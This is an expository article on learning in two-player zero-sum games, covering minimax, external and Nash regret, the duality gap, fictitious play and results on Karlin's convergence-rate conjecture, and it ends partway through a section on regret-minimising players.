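# Self-play in zero-sum games: convergence and regret when both players learn at once

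## What does it mean for two players to learn at once, and how is success measured?

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Chess, two-handed poker and penalty kicks are examples. In self-play, two learners play such a game against each other many times and adjust their strategies based on the results. Self-play has a strong record in practice. For example, Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, relied on it (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*).

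Self-play is harder to analyze than its record suggests because both players change at the same time. When one player improves against its opponent, the opponent has a reason to change, and that change may erase the improvement. Whether the players end up playing well depends on the learning rule, what each player can see, and how "playing well" is defined.

### Payoff matrices and the value of a game

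In the simplest zero-sum game, both players choose once, at the same time. The row player picks row $i$, the column player picks column $j$, and the column player pays the row player $A_{ij}$, an entry of the payoff matrix $A$. The row player wants this payment to be large, and the column player wants it to be small.

In matching pennies each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Rock-paper-scissors has this matrix, again from the row player's side:

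| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

What should a sensible player do in such a game? Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, works the question through with a penalty kick. The entries are invented but plausible, and they give the goals a kicker scores in ten attempts:

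| | Keeper right | Keeper middle | Keeper left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kick right** | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| **Kick middle** | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Kick left** | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always shoots right is sure of at least 5 goals, and no other single direction guarantees more. The keeper's best guarantee from a single choice is to concede at most 8, by always staying in the middle. These guarantees leave the number of goals undetermined between 5 and 8. If the kicker always shoots right, the keeper will start diving right, and the kicker will then want to shoot elsewhere.

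Randomising closes the interval. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, $x$ over the rows and $y$ over the columns, and the expected payoff is

$$x^\top A y = \sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij} y_j .$$

A penalty kicker who shoots right and left with probability 0.416 each, and down the middle with probability 0.168, scores about 71.7% of the time whatever the keeper does. A keeper who uses the same probabilities concedes at the same rate whatever the kicker does.

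The French mathematician Émile Borel saw the importance of mixed strategies but doubted that the two guarantees always meet. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they do. His minimax theorem states that for every payoff matrix

$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x x^\top A y .$$

The common number is the value of the game, written $v$. It is the average payoff that the row player can secure, and also the most that the column player can be made to concede. A pair $(x^*, y^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone is a Nash equilibrium:

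$$x^\top A y^* \le x^{*\top} A y^* \le x^{*\top} A y \quad \text{for all } x, y .$$

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined equilibrium for any number of players. He noted that in two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Neither need hold in other games. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors both have value 0. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time in matching pennies and uses each action a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors.

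Anyone who knows the whole matrix can compute an equilibrium by linear programming. Learning is useful when the players do not know the matrix or it is too large to write down.

### Why a learning opponent is not a fixed environment

Much of the theory of trial-and-error learning begins with the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. The learner wants to find the best machine while losing little money on the others. It can trust its records because the payout rates stay the same, so a machine's average payout over many pulls converges to its true rate.

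In a game, the rows of the matrix $A$ correspond to the machines in a bandit problem. If the column player uses strategy $y_t$ in round $t$, row $i$ has expected payoff $(A y_t)_i$. This payoff can change between rounds because $y_t$ can change, even though $A$ is fixed.

Suppose that in matching pennies the column player shows heads 40% of the time. Heads then earns the row player 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 a round, and tails earns +0.2, so a row player who works this out shifts to tails. The column player now loses more often with tails and shifts towards heads, say to 60%. Tails then earns the row player −0.2, but it still has the better average in the row player's records, which include many earlier rounds. The row player's own shift caused this change, because if it had kept mixing evenly, the column player would have earned the same from heads and tails and had no reason to move.

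Researchers call this non-stationarity. As *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) puts it, an environment that is stationary in principle can still look unstable to each agent in it, and the effect is stronger when the agents know less about one another's strategies. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), an agent's expected return can change while its own strategy stays the same, which invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent methods. The premise of the proofs no longer holds, but the methods may still converge, depending on the opponent.

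O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2021), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, measured how much a learner can lose by ignoring its opponent. They generated a random game with ten actions for the learner and five for its opponent, ran it for 1,000 rounds and averaged over 100 runs. The opponent had full access to the matrix and to the learner's current strategy, and always chose the most damaging reply. One learner ignored the opponent and used a standard bandit rule, which scored each action by its average past payoff plus a bonus for actions it had seldom tried. Its reward was negative 100% of the time and averaged −1.71. Another learner added the same kind of bonus to the entries of the matrix, then played an equilibrium of the resulting game. It averaged +0.30 against the same opponent.

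The result was quite different when the opponent was a "nature" player that switched at random to a new strategy every 50 rounds. The learner that ignored its opponent then had the higher average reward, 1.27 compared with 1.00, although it received negative rewards more often (14.1% of the time compared with 3.4%). The heavy losses came from an opponent that changed in response to the learner, while change alone did modest harm.

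How much a player can learn also depends on the opponent's strategy. When the column player mixes evenly in matching pennies, heads and tails give the row player the same expected payoff, so the row player can't tell from its payoffs which side would be better against a different opponent. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Harder Path* that in some two-by-two games, one player's equilibrium strategy makes all the other player's actions equivalent and so stops that player from learning, while a strategy close to equilibrium slows learning.

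### Regret against the past and regret against the value

Suppose the players have used strategies $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ over $T$ rounds. The oldest measure of how well each did is external regret, which is how much more the player would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{row}} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T (A y_t)_i - \sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Reg}_{\text{col}} = \sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t - \min_j \sum_{t=1}^T (A^\top x_t)_j .$$

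If the column player in rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in every round, rock earns the row player 0.4 a round and the even mix earns 0. A row player who sticks to the even mix for 1,000 rounds therefore has an external regret of 400.

Theorists want sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that regret per round shrinks to zero. Regret is $O(\sqrt{T})$ if it never exceeds some constant times $\sqrt{T}$. If the constant is 1, regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

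External regret is a sensible measure against an opponent who ignores the learner, but it can mislead when the opponent reacts. Suppose the column player in matching pennies always shows the opposite of the row player's previous coin. A row player who keeps showing heads then faces tails from the second round on and loses every time. Tails would have won each of those rounds against the same column plays, so the row player's external regret is about 2 a round. But if the row player had shown tails throughout, the column player would have shown heads, and the row player would have lost just as often. Low regret can mislead too. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) describes an algorithm that keeps its regret low while "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

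The 2012 work proposes policy regret, which compares the learner with what a fixed alternative would have earned once the opponent had reacted to that alternative. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) takes up the same criticism. Policy regret is the more natural measure, but the 2012 work also proves that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Positive results need an opponent with limited memory. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), for example, the opponent's strategy depends only on the learner's last $m$ strategies. An opponent that averages everything it has seen has no such limit, so these results do not cover ordinary self-play. External regret remains in use because, in a zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' external regrets divided by $T$ measures how far their average strategies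 are from equilibrium, whatever either player was reacting to.

Nash regret replaces hindsight with the value of the game. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, uses it for a row player who faces an arbitrary opponent:

$$\mathrm{NashReg}_{\text{row}} = T v - \sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t .$$

A row player with small Nash regret has earned close to the game's value or more, even if the opponent knew the matrix and saw each mixed strategy in advance. Nash regret can be negative because the opponent may play badly. For example, a row player who always plays rock against the opponent who plays (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) has a Nash regret of −0.4 a round. Nash regret never exceeds external regret, because some fixed action earns at least $v$ against the opponent's average strategy.

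Which of the two to prefer depends on the player's purpose. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that Exp3, a bandit algorithm built to keep external regret low, would drift towards always playing rock against the (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) opponent and win an average of 0.4 a round. Their own algorithms would learn the even mix and average zero. If the opponent then switched to paper, Exp3 would lose heavily until it adjusted, while the even mix would still average zero.

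*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark between the two, the value of a restricted game in which the opponent may use only the strategies it actually played. If the opponent never changes strategy, regret against this benchmark is external regret. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the benchmark is 0.4 a round, and it falls to about 0.13 if the opponent also uses (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) at some point. The more varied the opponent's play, the closer the benchmark comes to the value of the full game. The paper studies Markov games, which have states and in which both players' actions determine the reward and the next state.

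All these quantities depend on the matrix, which the learner does not know, so we need to state which games a guarantee covers. Worst-case regret is the highest Nash regret over a given class of games. Bayesian regret is the average Nash regret under a prior, a probability distribution over the games the learner might be facing. It is the usual measure for posterior sampling, which draws one game from the learner's current beliefs and plays an optimal strategy for it.

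### The duality gap

Nash regret works for one player facing an arbitrary opponent, but it is a poor measure of two players learning together. The column player's Nash regret, $\sum_t x_t^\top A y_t - Tv$, is the negative of the row player's, so the two always sum to zero.

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors always play rock. Every round is a draw, the value is 0, and each player has zero Nash regret for ever. Yet either could switch to paper and win every round. Taking absolute values does not help. O'Donoghue and colleagues plot the cumulative absolute difference between payoff and value in their self-play experiments, which they call a loose measure of distance from equilibrium, and for two players stuck on rock that difference is zero as well. (They also plot how far the strategies themselves are from equilibrium, which would reveal the problem.)

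The duality gap counts what each player could gain by deviating:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x, y) = \max_i (A y)_i - \min_j (A^\top x)_j .$$

Adding and subtracting $x^\top A y$ splits the gap into the amounts each player would gain by switching to a best response. Neither gain can be negative, and both are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. When both players play rock, each would gain 1 by switching to paper, so the gap is 2. Some authors call this the Nash gap or the exploitability gap.

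The cumulative duality gap is the sum over all rounds, $\sum_t \mathrm{Gap}(x_t, y_t)$. As Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, note, it is at least the sum of the two external regrets. The reason takes one line. When the two external regrets are added, the payoffs actually received cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{row}} + \mathrm{Reg}_{\text{col}} = \max_i \sum_t (A y_t)_i - \min_j \sum_t (A^\top x_t)_j \;\le\; \sum_t \Big( \max_i (A y_t)_i - \min_j (A^\top x_t)_j \Big) .$$

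On the left, each player must choose one action for the whole game. On the right, each may choose a new best response every round, and so does at least as well.

The difference between the two sides can be as large as possible. Suppose two players of matching pennies each turn over their coin after losing a round. Starting from two heads, play runs heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads, and then repeats. Over each cycle, both players show heads half the time and win half the rounds. Neither would have done better with a fixed action, so both external regrets are zero. But in every round the loser could have won by showing the other face, so the gap is always 2.

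The table gives the measures per round, over a long run, for this cycle and for several ways of playing rock-paper-scissors.

| How they play | Row's Nash regret | Column's Nash regret | Sum of external regrets | Duality gap of the strategies played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the even mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always play rock | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Row uses the even mix, column uses (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
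| Row always plays rock, column uses (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Matching pennies, loser turns the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### Average play and current play

Whether the coin-turning players converge depends on which strategies are measured. Their average iterate, the time-average of all the strategies played so far, is an exact equilibrium after every full cycle. Their last iterate, the strategy in use now, always loses to an alert opponent. Nguyen and colleagues also list the best iterate, the pair of strategies with the smallest gap so far.

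Average-iterate convergence is enough for solving a game offline. The program outputs only the average of its self-play strategies, so poor play along the way doesn't matter. A small cumulative gap guarantees this kind of convergence, since the gap of the average strategies is never larger than the average of the gaps.

There are two common reasons to want the players' current strategies to converge, and not only their averages. First, averaging is easy when a strategy is a short table of probabilities, but Fiegel and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to average strategies stored in neural networks. Second, some systems have to perform while they learn. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, stress that last-iterate convergence requires a reasonably good strategy in every round, while low regret requires one only in most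 rounds. A cumulative gap of 100 after 10,000 rounds could include 50 rounds as bad as both players showing rock, and those could be the 50 most recent rounds.

Even if the last-iterate gap shrinks to zero, the players' strategies may not settle down. Nguyen and colleagues note that in a game with several equilibria, the strategies can get ever closer to the set of equilibria without converging to any one of them.

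### What the players see, and who controls them

With full information, a player learns after each round what every action would have earned. In the formulation of *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), the row player observes the whole vector $A y_t$. Against the (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) opponent, the exact payoffs are 0.4 for rock, −0.4 for paper and 0 for scissors. This suits a program that has the rules of the game and can compute the payoffs of actions it did not play.

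With bandit feedback, the player sees only the payoff of the action it took, usually with noise. If it played rock against scissors, it sees a number that is 1 on average and doesn't learn what paper would have earned. Often it also sees the opponent's action. Hait and colleagues give the examples of companies that watch competitors' prices and defenders who observe which targets an attacker has probed. The player can then estimate the payoff matrix entry by entry. If it can't see the opponent's action, it knows only that rock earned about 1 this time. If rock earns less next week, it can't tell whether the earlier payoffs were lucky or the opponent has changed. Results for this hardest setting matter because many real players are in it, and because an algorithm that never uses the opponent's actions works whether or not they are visible.

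Settings also differ in who controls the players. In coordinated self-play, one learner chooses both $x_t$ and $y_t$ from a shared record of all past play. This is the natural arrangement for solving a game in simulation, and it lets the learner deliberately explore a cell of the matrix that it knows little about. In uncoupled learning, each player updates from its own observations, with no communication. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) uses a strict version in which each player receives a single number per round and never sees the other's actions or strategies. An independent learner is an uncoupled learner that treats the opponent as part of the environment, as the bandit learner does in O'Donoghue and colleagues' experiment.

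Uncoupled rules suit players who have different owners or cannot communicate. They are also simpler, since nobody has to maintain a joint record. But "uncoupled" is hard to define precisely. Fiegel and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat informal, because each player's payoff depends on the other's action, and two programs could in principle pass messages through deliberately odd strategies.

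A guarantee for two uncoupled learners that run the same algorithm may not hold against an unknown opponent. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to the self-play literature in general, because outside the laboratory an agent may meet opponents whose learning rules and objectives it does not know. Nash regret against an arbitrary opponent measures how well a single player does in that case. The duality gap measures both players together, and bounds on it usually assume that both follow the prescribed rule.

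## What happens when each player simply best-responds to the other's past play?

In fictitious play, each player in a repeated game assumes the opponent will keep playing as it has so far. The player counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats those frequencies as a mixed strategy, and plays an action that does best against it. George W. Brown proposed this procedure in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper as a way to solve zero-sum games.

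Let $\bar x_t$ and $\bar y_t$ be the players' average iterates after $t$ rounds. In the next round they choose

$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i (A \bar y_t)_i , \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j (A^\top \bar x_t)_j ,$$

and each average then moves a little towards the action just played:

$$\bar x_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar x_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\, e_{i_{t+1}} ,$$

where $e_i$ is the strategy that always plays action $i$. The column player's average moves in the same way. The first actions are arbitrary, and if several actions are equally good, a tie-breaking rule picks one. This is the modern version. According to Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Brown's 1951 process differs from it in the order in which the players update their beliefs.

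A player can follow this rule without knowing the matrix. For each of its actions, it can keep a running total, called the action's score, of what that action would have earned against the opponent's past play, and then play the action with the highest score. Fictitious play is therefore an uncoupled rule for players with full information.

### Rock-paper-scissors and its lengthening runs

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so the players always have the same scores and choose the same action. The table gives the scores at the end of each run of the same action.

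| After round | Run just finished | Rock's score | Paper's score | Scissors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock, 1 round | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | paper, 3 rounds | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | scissors, 5 rounds | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 16 | rock, 7 rounds | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| 25 | paper, 9 rounds | −7 | 3 | 4 |
| 36 | scissors, 11 rounds | 4 | −8 | 4 |

While both players show rock, rock's score stays the same, paper's rises by 1 a round and scissors' falls by 1. The run ends when paper overtakes rock. After round 9 paper is 6 points behind rock, so it needs 7 rounds to pass. By then scissors is 8 points behind paper, so the run of paper lasts 9 rounds before scissors passes it. Each run leaves one action further behind, so the next run must be longer for that action to catch up.

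Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact pattern. After $9k^2$ rounds, each player has used rock $3k^2 - 2k$ times, paper $3k^2$ times and scissors $3k^2 + 2k$ times, and the best score is $2k$. The next three runs last $6k+1$, $6k+3$ and $6k+5$ rounds. When both players share the same history in a game of this kind, the duality gap of their averages is twice the best score divided by the number of rounds, which here is

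$$\frac{2 \cdot 2k}{9k^2} = \frac{4}{9k} .$$

After 900 rounds ($k = 10$), the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the gap is 0.044. After 90,000 rounds, they are 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200, and the gap is 0.0044. The gap is ten times smaller after a hundred times as many rounds, so it shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$.

Only the players' average strategies improve. In each round the two players choose the same action as each other, and either could have won by switching, so the duality gap of the strategies played is 2 in round 90,000, as it was in round 1. By then the players change action only about once every 600 rounds.

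Each player's external regret is nevertheless just 20 after 900 rounds, because every round is a draw and the best fixed action would have earned only its score of $2k$. This low regret depends on the opponent following the same rule. Fictitious play has no randomness beyond its tie-breaking, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict it. In matching pennies, such an opponent would win every round. The better of always playing heads and always playing tails would at least have broken even, so the loser's external regret would average at least 1 per round. Regularised learning rules avoid this weakness by spreading their play over several actions.

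### Robinson's theorem and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) proved that under fictitious play in any zero-sum matrix game, the duality gap of the players' average strategies tends to zero, whatever their first actions and however they break ties. This guarantee does not extend to all games. Lloyd Shapley later constructed a non-zero-sum game with three actions per player in which fictitious play does not converge.

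Robinson's proof works by induction, removing one row or one column of the matrix at a time. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, point out that unravelling the induction gives a rate for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_t, \bar y_t) = O\!\left(t^{-1/(m+n-2)}\right) .$$

This rate is very slow. For rock-paper-scissors the bound is $t^{-1/4}$, so making the gap ten times smaller could take 10,000 times as many rounds, though it actually takes 100 times as many. For a 10-by-10 game the bound is $t^{-1/18}$, so the same reduction could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds.

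Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $O(t^{-1/2})$ in every zero-sum game. The conjecture was plausible because many other learning rules achieve that rate, and continuous-time fictitious play does even better, with a gap of order $1/t$. Experiments also tended to show the conjectured rate. But nobody proved the conjecture, and for half a century nobody improved on Robinson's bound.

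Daskalakis and Pan found that the rate of convergence depends on how the players break ties. In their game, each player picks a number from 1 to $n$, and the column player pays 1 if the numbers match, so the payoff matrix is the identity. Ties are very common in this game, and if the players may break them arbitrarily, the gap can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$.

The construction for three numbers starts when the row player has used all three equally often. The row player then repeats 3 while the column player plays 1 and 2 until the column player's counts are level. Both players next play only 1 and 2, breaking ties so that the two-number game converges slowly, until the row player's counts are level again. This adds the gap from the two-number game to the existing gap, and the process repeats. Each larger game contains the next smaller one in the same way.

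This disproved what Daskalakis and Pan called the strong form of Karlin's conjecture, in which ties may be broken in any way. The weak form, with ties broken randomly or by a fixed rule, remained open, but later results supported it in special cases. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved the $t^{-1/2}$ rate for matrices with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, provided each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority. That class includes the identity matrix, so the slow convergence that Daskalakis and Pan found came from how ties were broken, not from the payoffs. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved the same rate for weighted generalisations of rock-paper-scissors in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), assuming that both players start in the same way and share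 a tie-breaking rule.

### How a game without ties can slow convergence

Wang disproved the weak form in 2025 with a 10-by-10 game in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. No ties occur after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence.

The idea comes from how scores grow in rock-paper-scissors. The best score reaches 2 after 9 rounds, 20 after 900 and 200 after 90,000, so it rises more and more slowly. If play could return to its early pattern while keeping the score already gained, the best score would rise quickly again. The gap, which is twice the best score divided by $t$, would then shrink more slowly.

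Wang's game does this with two loops. Nine of the ten actions form three blocks, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors. In the inner loop, both players stay within one block and cycle through its actions in lengthening runs. The payoffs between blocks steadily raise the scores in the next block and lower those in the previous one. When the next block's scores overtake the current block's, play moves there, and the outer loop repeats this through the three blocks indefinitely. By the time play returns to a block, play in the other two has brought its scores close together again, at a higher level. The players use the tenth action only in the first round, to set up the starting scores.

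The arithmetic is short. The $k$-th stay in a block begins after about $36k^3$ rounds, when the best score is about $2k^2$, so the gap is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 2k^2}{36k^3} = \frac{1}{9k} ,$$

and $k$ grows as $t^{1/3}$. Bringing the gap down to 0.001 takes about 1.8 million rounds in rock-paper-scissors and more than 50 million in Wang's game.

Convergence can be slower still. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks at exactly the order of $t^{-1/k}$. The first three games have 4, 11 and 20 actions and rates of $t^{-1/2}$, $t^{-1/3}$ and $t^{-1/4}$. Both players must start with a given action, after which every best response is unique. Therefore no fixed exponent $c > 0$, however small, guarantees a rate of $t^{-c}$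 in all zero-sum games.

The construction starts with rock-paper-scissors. Each new game contains the previous one intact and adds one "endpoint" action and two groups of "reset" actions. The step from $t^{-1/2}$ to $t^{-1/3}$ works as follows.

1. In its $q$-th outer phase, play goes through $q$ cycles of rock-paper-scissors. They take about $q^2$ rounds, up to a constant factor, and raise the best score by $q$.
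2. The endpoint action has trailed throughout. Its payoffs bring it into the lead just as the last cycle ends, and both players use it once.
3. That single round puts a reset action in the lead. The reset actions take turns for another $q^2$ rounds or so. The first group lowers the scores of rock, paper and scissors, and the second group raises them again. At the end the differences between the three scores are those of a much earlier cycle, but all three scores are higher.
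4. The next outer phase begins from there with $q+1$ cycles.

After $q$ outer phases, the best score is of order $q^2$ and the elapsed time is of order $q^3$, so the gap is of order $1/q$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Nesting this game inside another set of endpoint and reset actions gives a best score of order $q^3$ after $q^4$ rounds, and each further layer raises both powers by one. The hard part of the proof is choosing a single matrix in advance that brings in every action at the right moment in infinitely many phases of growing length.

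Starting in the summer of 2026, the three mathematicians developed the construction by working back and forth with two ChatGPT models (5.6 Sol and 6 Astra) and an early internal build of Google's Gemini 4 Pro. Their first result was a game with rate $t^{-1/4}$. ChatGPT then helped develop the general recursion, and Gemini helped simplify the construction and its proof. ChatGPT also helped write a version for Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. The checked version covers the full recursive construction, the uniqueness of the best responses and the rate. A team at Google obtained a similar result with an internal Gemini model.

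These games settle Karlin's conjecture as a claim about all matrices, but they are weak evidence about the games people solve in practice. In Abernethy and colleagues' game with rate $t^{-1/4}$, the first outer phase alone takes about $10^{67}$ rounds. Their 11-action game has some payoffs as small as $10^{-23}$ and others above a million. When they scale the games so that the largest payoff is 1, the gap of the 11-action game follows roughly $3.2 \times 10^{-11} \cdot t^{-1/3}$, against $0.108 \cdot t^{-1/2}$ for the 4-action game. By these formulas, the game with the worse rate has the smaller gap until about round $10^{57}$. The extreme numbers come from cautious choices in the proof, and Abernethy and colleagues do not say that slow convergence requires them. Wang's game, whose slowdown is visible within millions of rounds, shows that at least the $t^{-1/3}$ rate does not require such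 extreme numbers.

The worst rate for a game of a given size is still unknown when tie-breaking plays no role. With 20 actions per player, the new construction converges at a rate of $t^{-1/4}$, while Robinson's proof guarantees only $t^{-1/38}$. No one has a general description of the games where Karlin's rate holds, and his conjecture remains open for games with random payoffs.

### Averages that never settle

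Robinson's theorem says that the average strategies approach the set of equilibria, but not that they settle on one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some games they never do. The simplest example has two rows and three columns:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The column player can hold its loss to exactly 1/4, the value of the game, by playing the right column. The row player guarantees itself 1/4 with any mix that plays the top row between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so all of these mixes are equilibrium strategies.

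Suppose the row player's average lies inside this range and top has the higher score. The column player's best reply is right, which pays both rows the same amount. Top therefore keeps its lead, and the row player goes on choosing top until its average passes three quarters. The column player then switches to middle, which rewards bottom, and bottom soon takes the lead. The row player's average falls back to one quarter, where the same thing happens in reverse. Each crossing takes about twice as many rounds as came before it, so the swings take longer each time but stay the same size. Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds shows the average going back and forth between the two limits.

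The theorem shows that, under four conditions, one player's average strategy does not converge, whatever the tie-breaking rule. First, neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy beats against everything the opponent can do. Second, the set of equilibrium strategies for the player whose average fails to converge has positive measure, so it fills a region of that player's strategy space. With three actions, a line of equilibria is not enough. Third, every strategy in that set uses every action with positive probability. Fourth, that player's starting average lies outside the set, as it does when the player starts with no history.

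The proof treats the interior and the boundary of the set separately. In the interior, as in the example, the opponent's reply gives all actions the same payoff, so whichever action leads keeps leading until the average leaves the interior. At the boundary, the opponent keeps departing from its equilibrium action, and these departures never give all of the player's actions the same payoff. The actions' scores drift apart, and the lower-scoring actions don't catch up often enough for the average to stay in one place.

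The title is broader than the result. Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, so averages that approach the set of equilibria must converge to that point. Games whose payoffs come from a continuous random distribution also have a single equilibrium, with probability one. Multiple equilibria are more likely when payoffs are whole numbers or have some other regular structure. In games that meet Moon's conditions, the duality gap still shrinks to zero, but a player that waits for its own average strategy to settle before it stops learning would never stop.

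### Changing the step or the choice of action

In round $t+1$, fictitious play moves each player's average strategy a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way toward the best response, whether or not a step of that size reduces the duality gap. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead choose the step size in each round that minimizes the gap.

Always taking the step that minimizes the gap can leave play stuck. Starting from rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best first step is 2/3 of the way to paper, which gives the mix (1/3, 2/3, 0). Paper and scissors are now equally good replies. If the tie goes to paper, any further step towards it increases the gap, so the best step is zero and play stops with the gap at 2/3. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore require every step to be at least some small number $\delta$, and call the result Almost Greedy Fictitious Play.

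They state a rate of $O(1/(\kappa T))$, where $\kappa$ depends on the game, which would match fictitious play in continuous time. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because they could not bound $\kappa$, so the theorem does not show how long any particular game will take. They define $\kappa$ as the supremum, over all non-equilibrium strategy pairs, of the best responses' lead over the next-best actions divided by the duality gap. But the proof needs this ratio to be at least $\kappa$ wherever the algorithm goes, which a supremum does not ensure. With a fixed $\delta$, the method also reaches only an approximate equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the duality gap levelled off just under 0.01.

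The experiments are more persuasive. In random games with 50 and 500 actions per player, the duality gap fell roughly as the number of actions divided by $T$. On the 50-action game, ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds to reach a gap of $10^{-4}$, while the new method took just over 4, even though each of its rounds takes more computation. The method requires coordinated self-play, because finding the best step depends on the duality gap, which is computed from both players' averages.

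Other variants, such as optimistic fictitious play, keep the players uncoupled. Here each player counts the opponent's latest action twice, as a forecast of the next one. *Optimism Without Regularization* proves that, for a restricted class of payoff matrices, the sum of the two players' external regrets stays below a constant. The duality gap of the average strategies is this sum divided by $T$, so it is of order $1/T$.

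Stochastic fictitious play adds random noise to the scores before each player picks the highest. Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, used a form of noise that makes the procedure equivalent to a regularised learning rule. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and at most $n$ actions per player, they proved that with noise suited to the number of rounds, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most

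$$\frac{2 + \sqrt{2 \ln n}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

with probability at least one half. If a run fails, the players can start again. This is the rate that Karlin hoped for, in every game, and the number of actions hardly matters. For any game with ten actions per player, 172,000 rounds are enough for an even chance of a gap of 0.01 or less. The advantage is largest in games that are hard for ordinary fictitious play. In their experiments on random games, the noise did not speed up convergence.

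## Why do two regret-minimising players reach equilibrium on average, and how fast?

Fictitious play finds an equilibrium on average, but an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it. Other learning rules keep external regret low against any opponent. If both players of a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies must be close to equilibrium, and the size of their regrets limits how far away they can be.

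### From two regrets to one duality gap

The two players' external regrets, as derived earlier, add up to $\max_i \sum_t (A y_t)_i - \min_j \sum_t (A^\top x_t)_j$. Since expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, the average of $(A y_t)_i$ over the rounds is $(A \bar y_T)_i$, and the same holds for the columns. Dividing the sum by $T$ therefore gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{row}} + \mathrm{Reg}_{\text{col}}}{T} = \max_i (A \bar y_T)_i - \min_j (A^\top \bar x_T)_j = \mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) .$$

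After 900 rounds of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, each player has a regret of 20, so the identity gives a gap of $(20 + 20)/900 \approx 0.044$, which matches the value found earlier. The identity holds however the players choose their strategies, even if they use different rules. The two regrets can't both be negative, because the gap is never negative.

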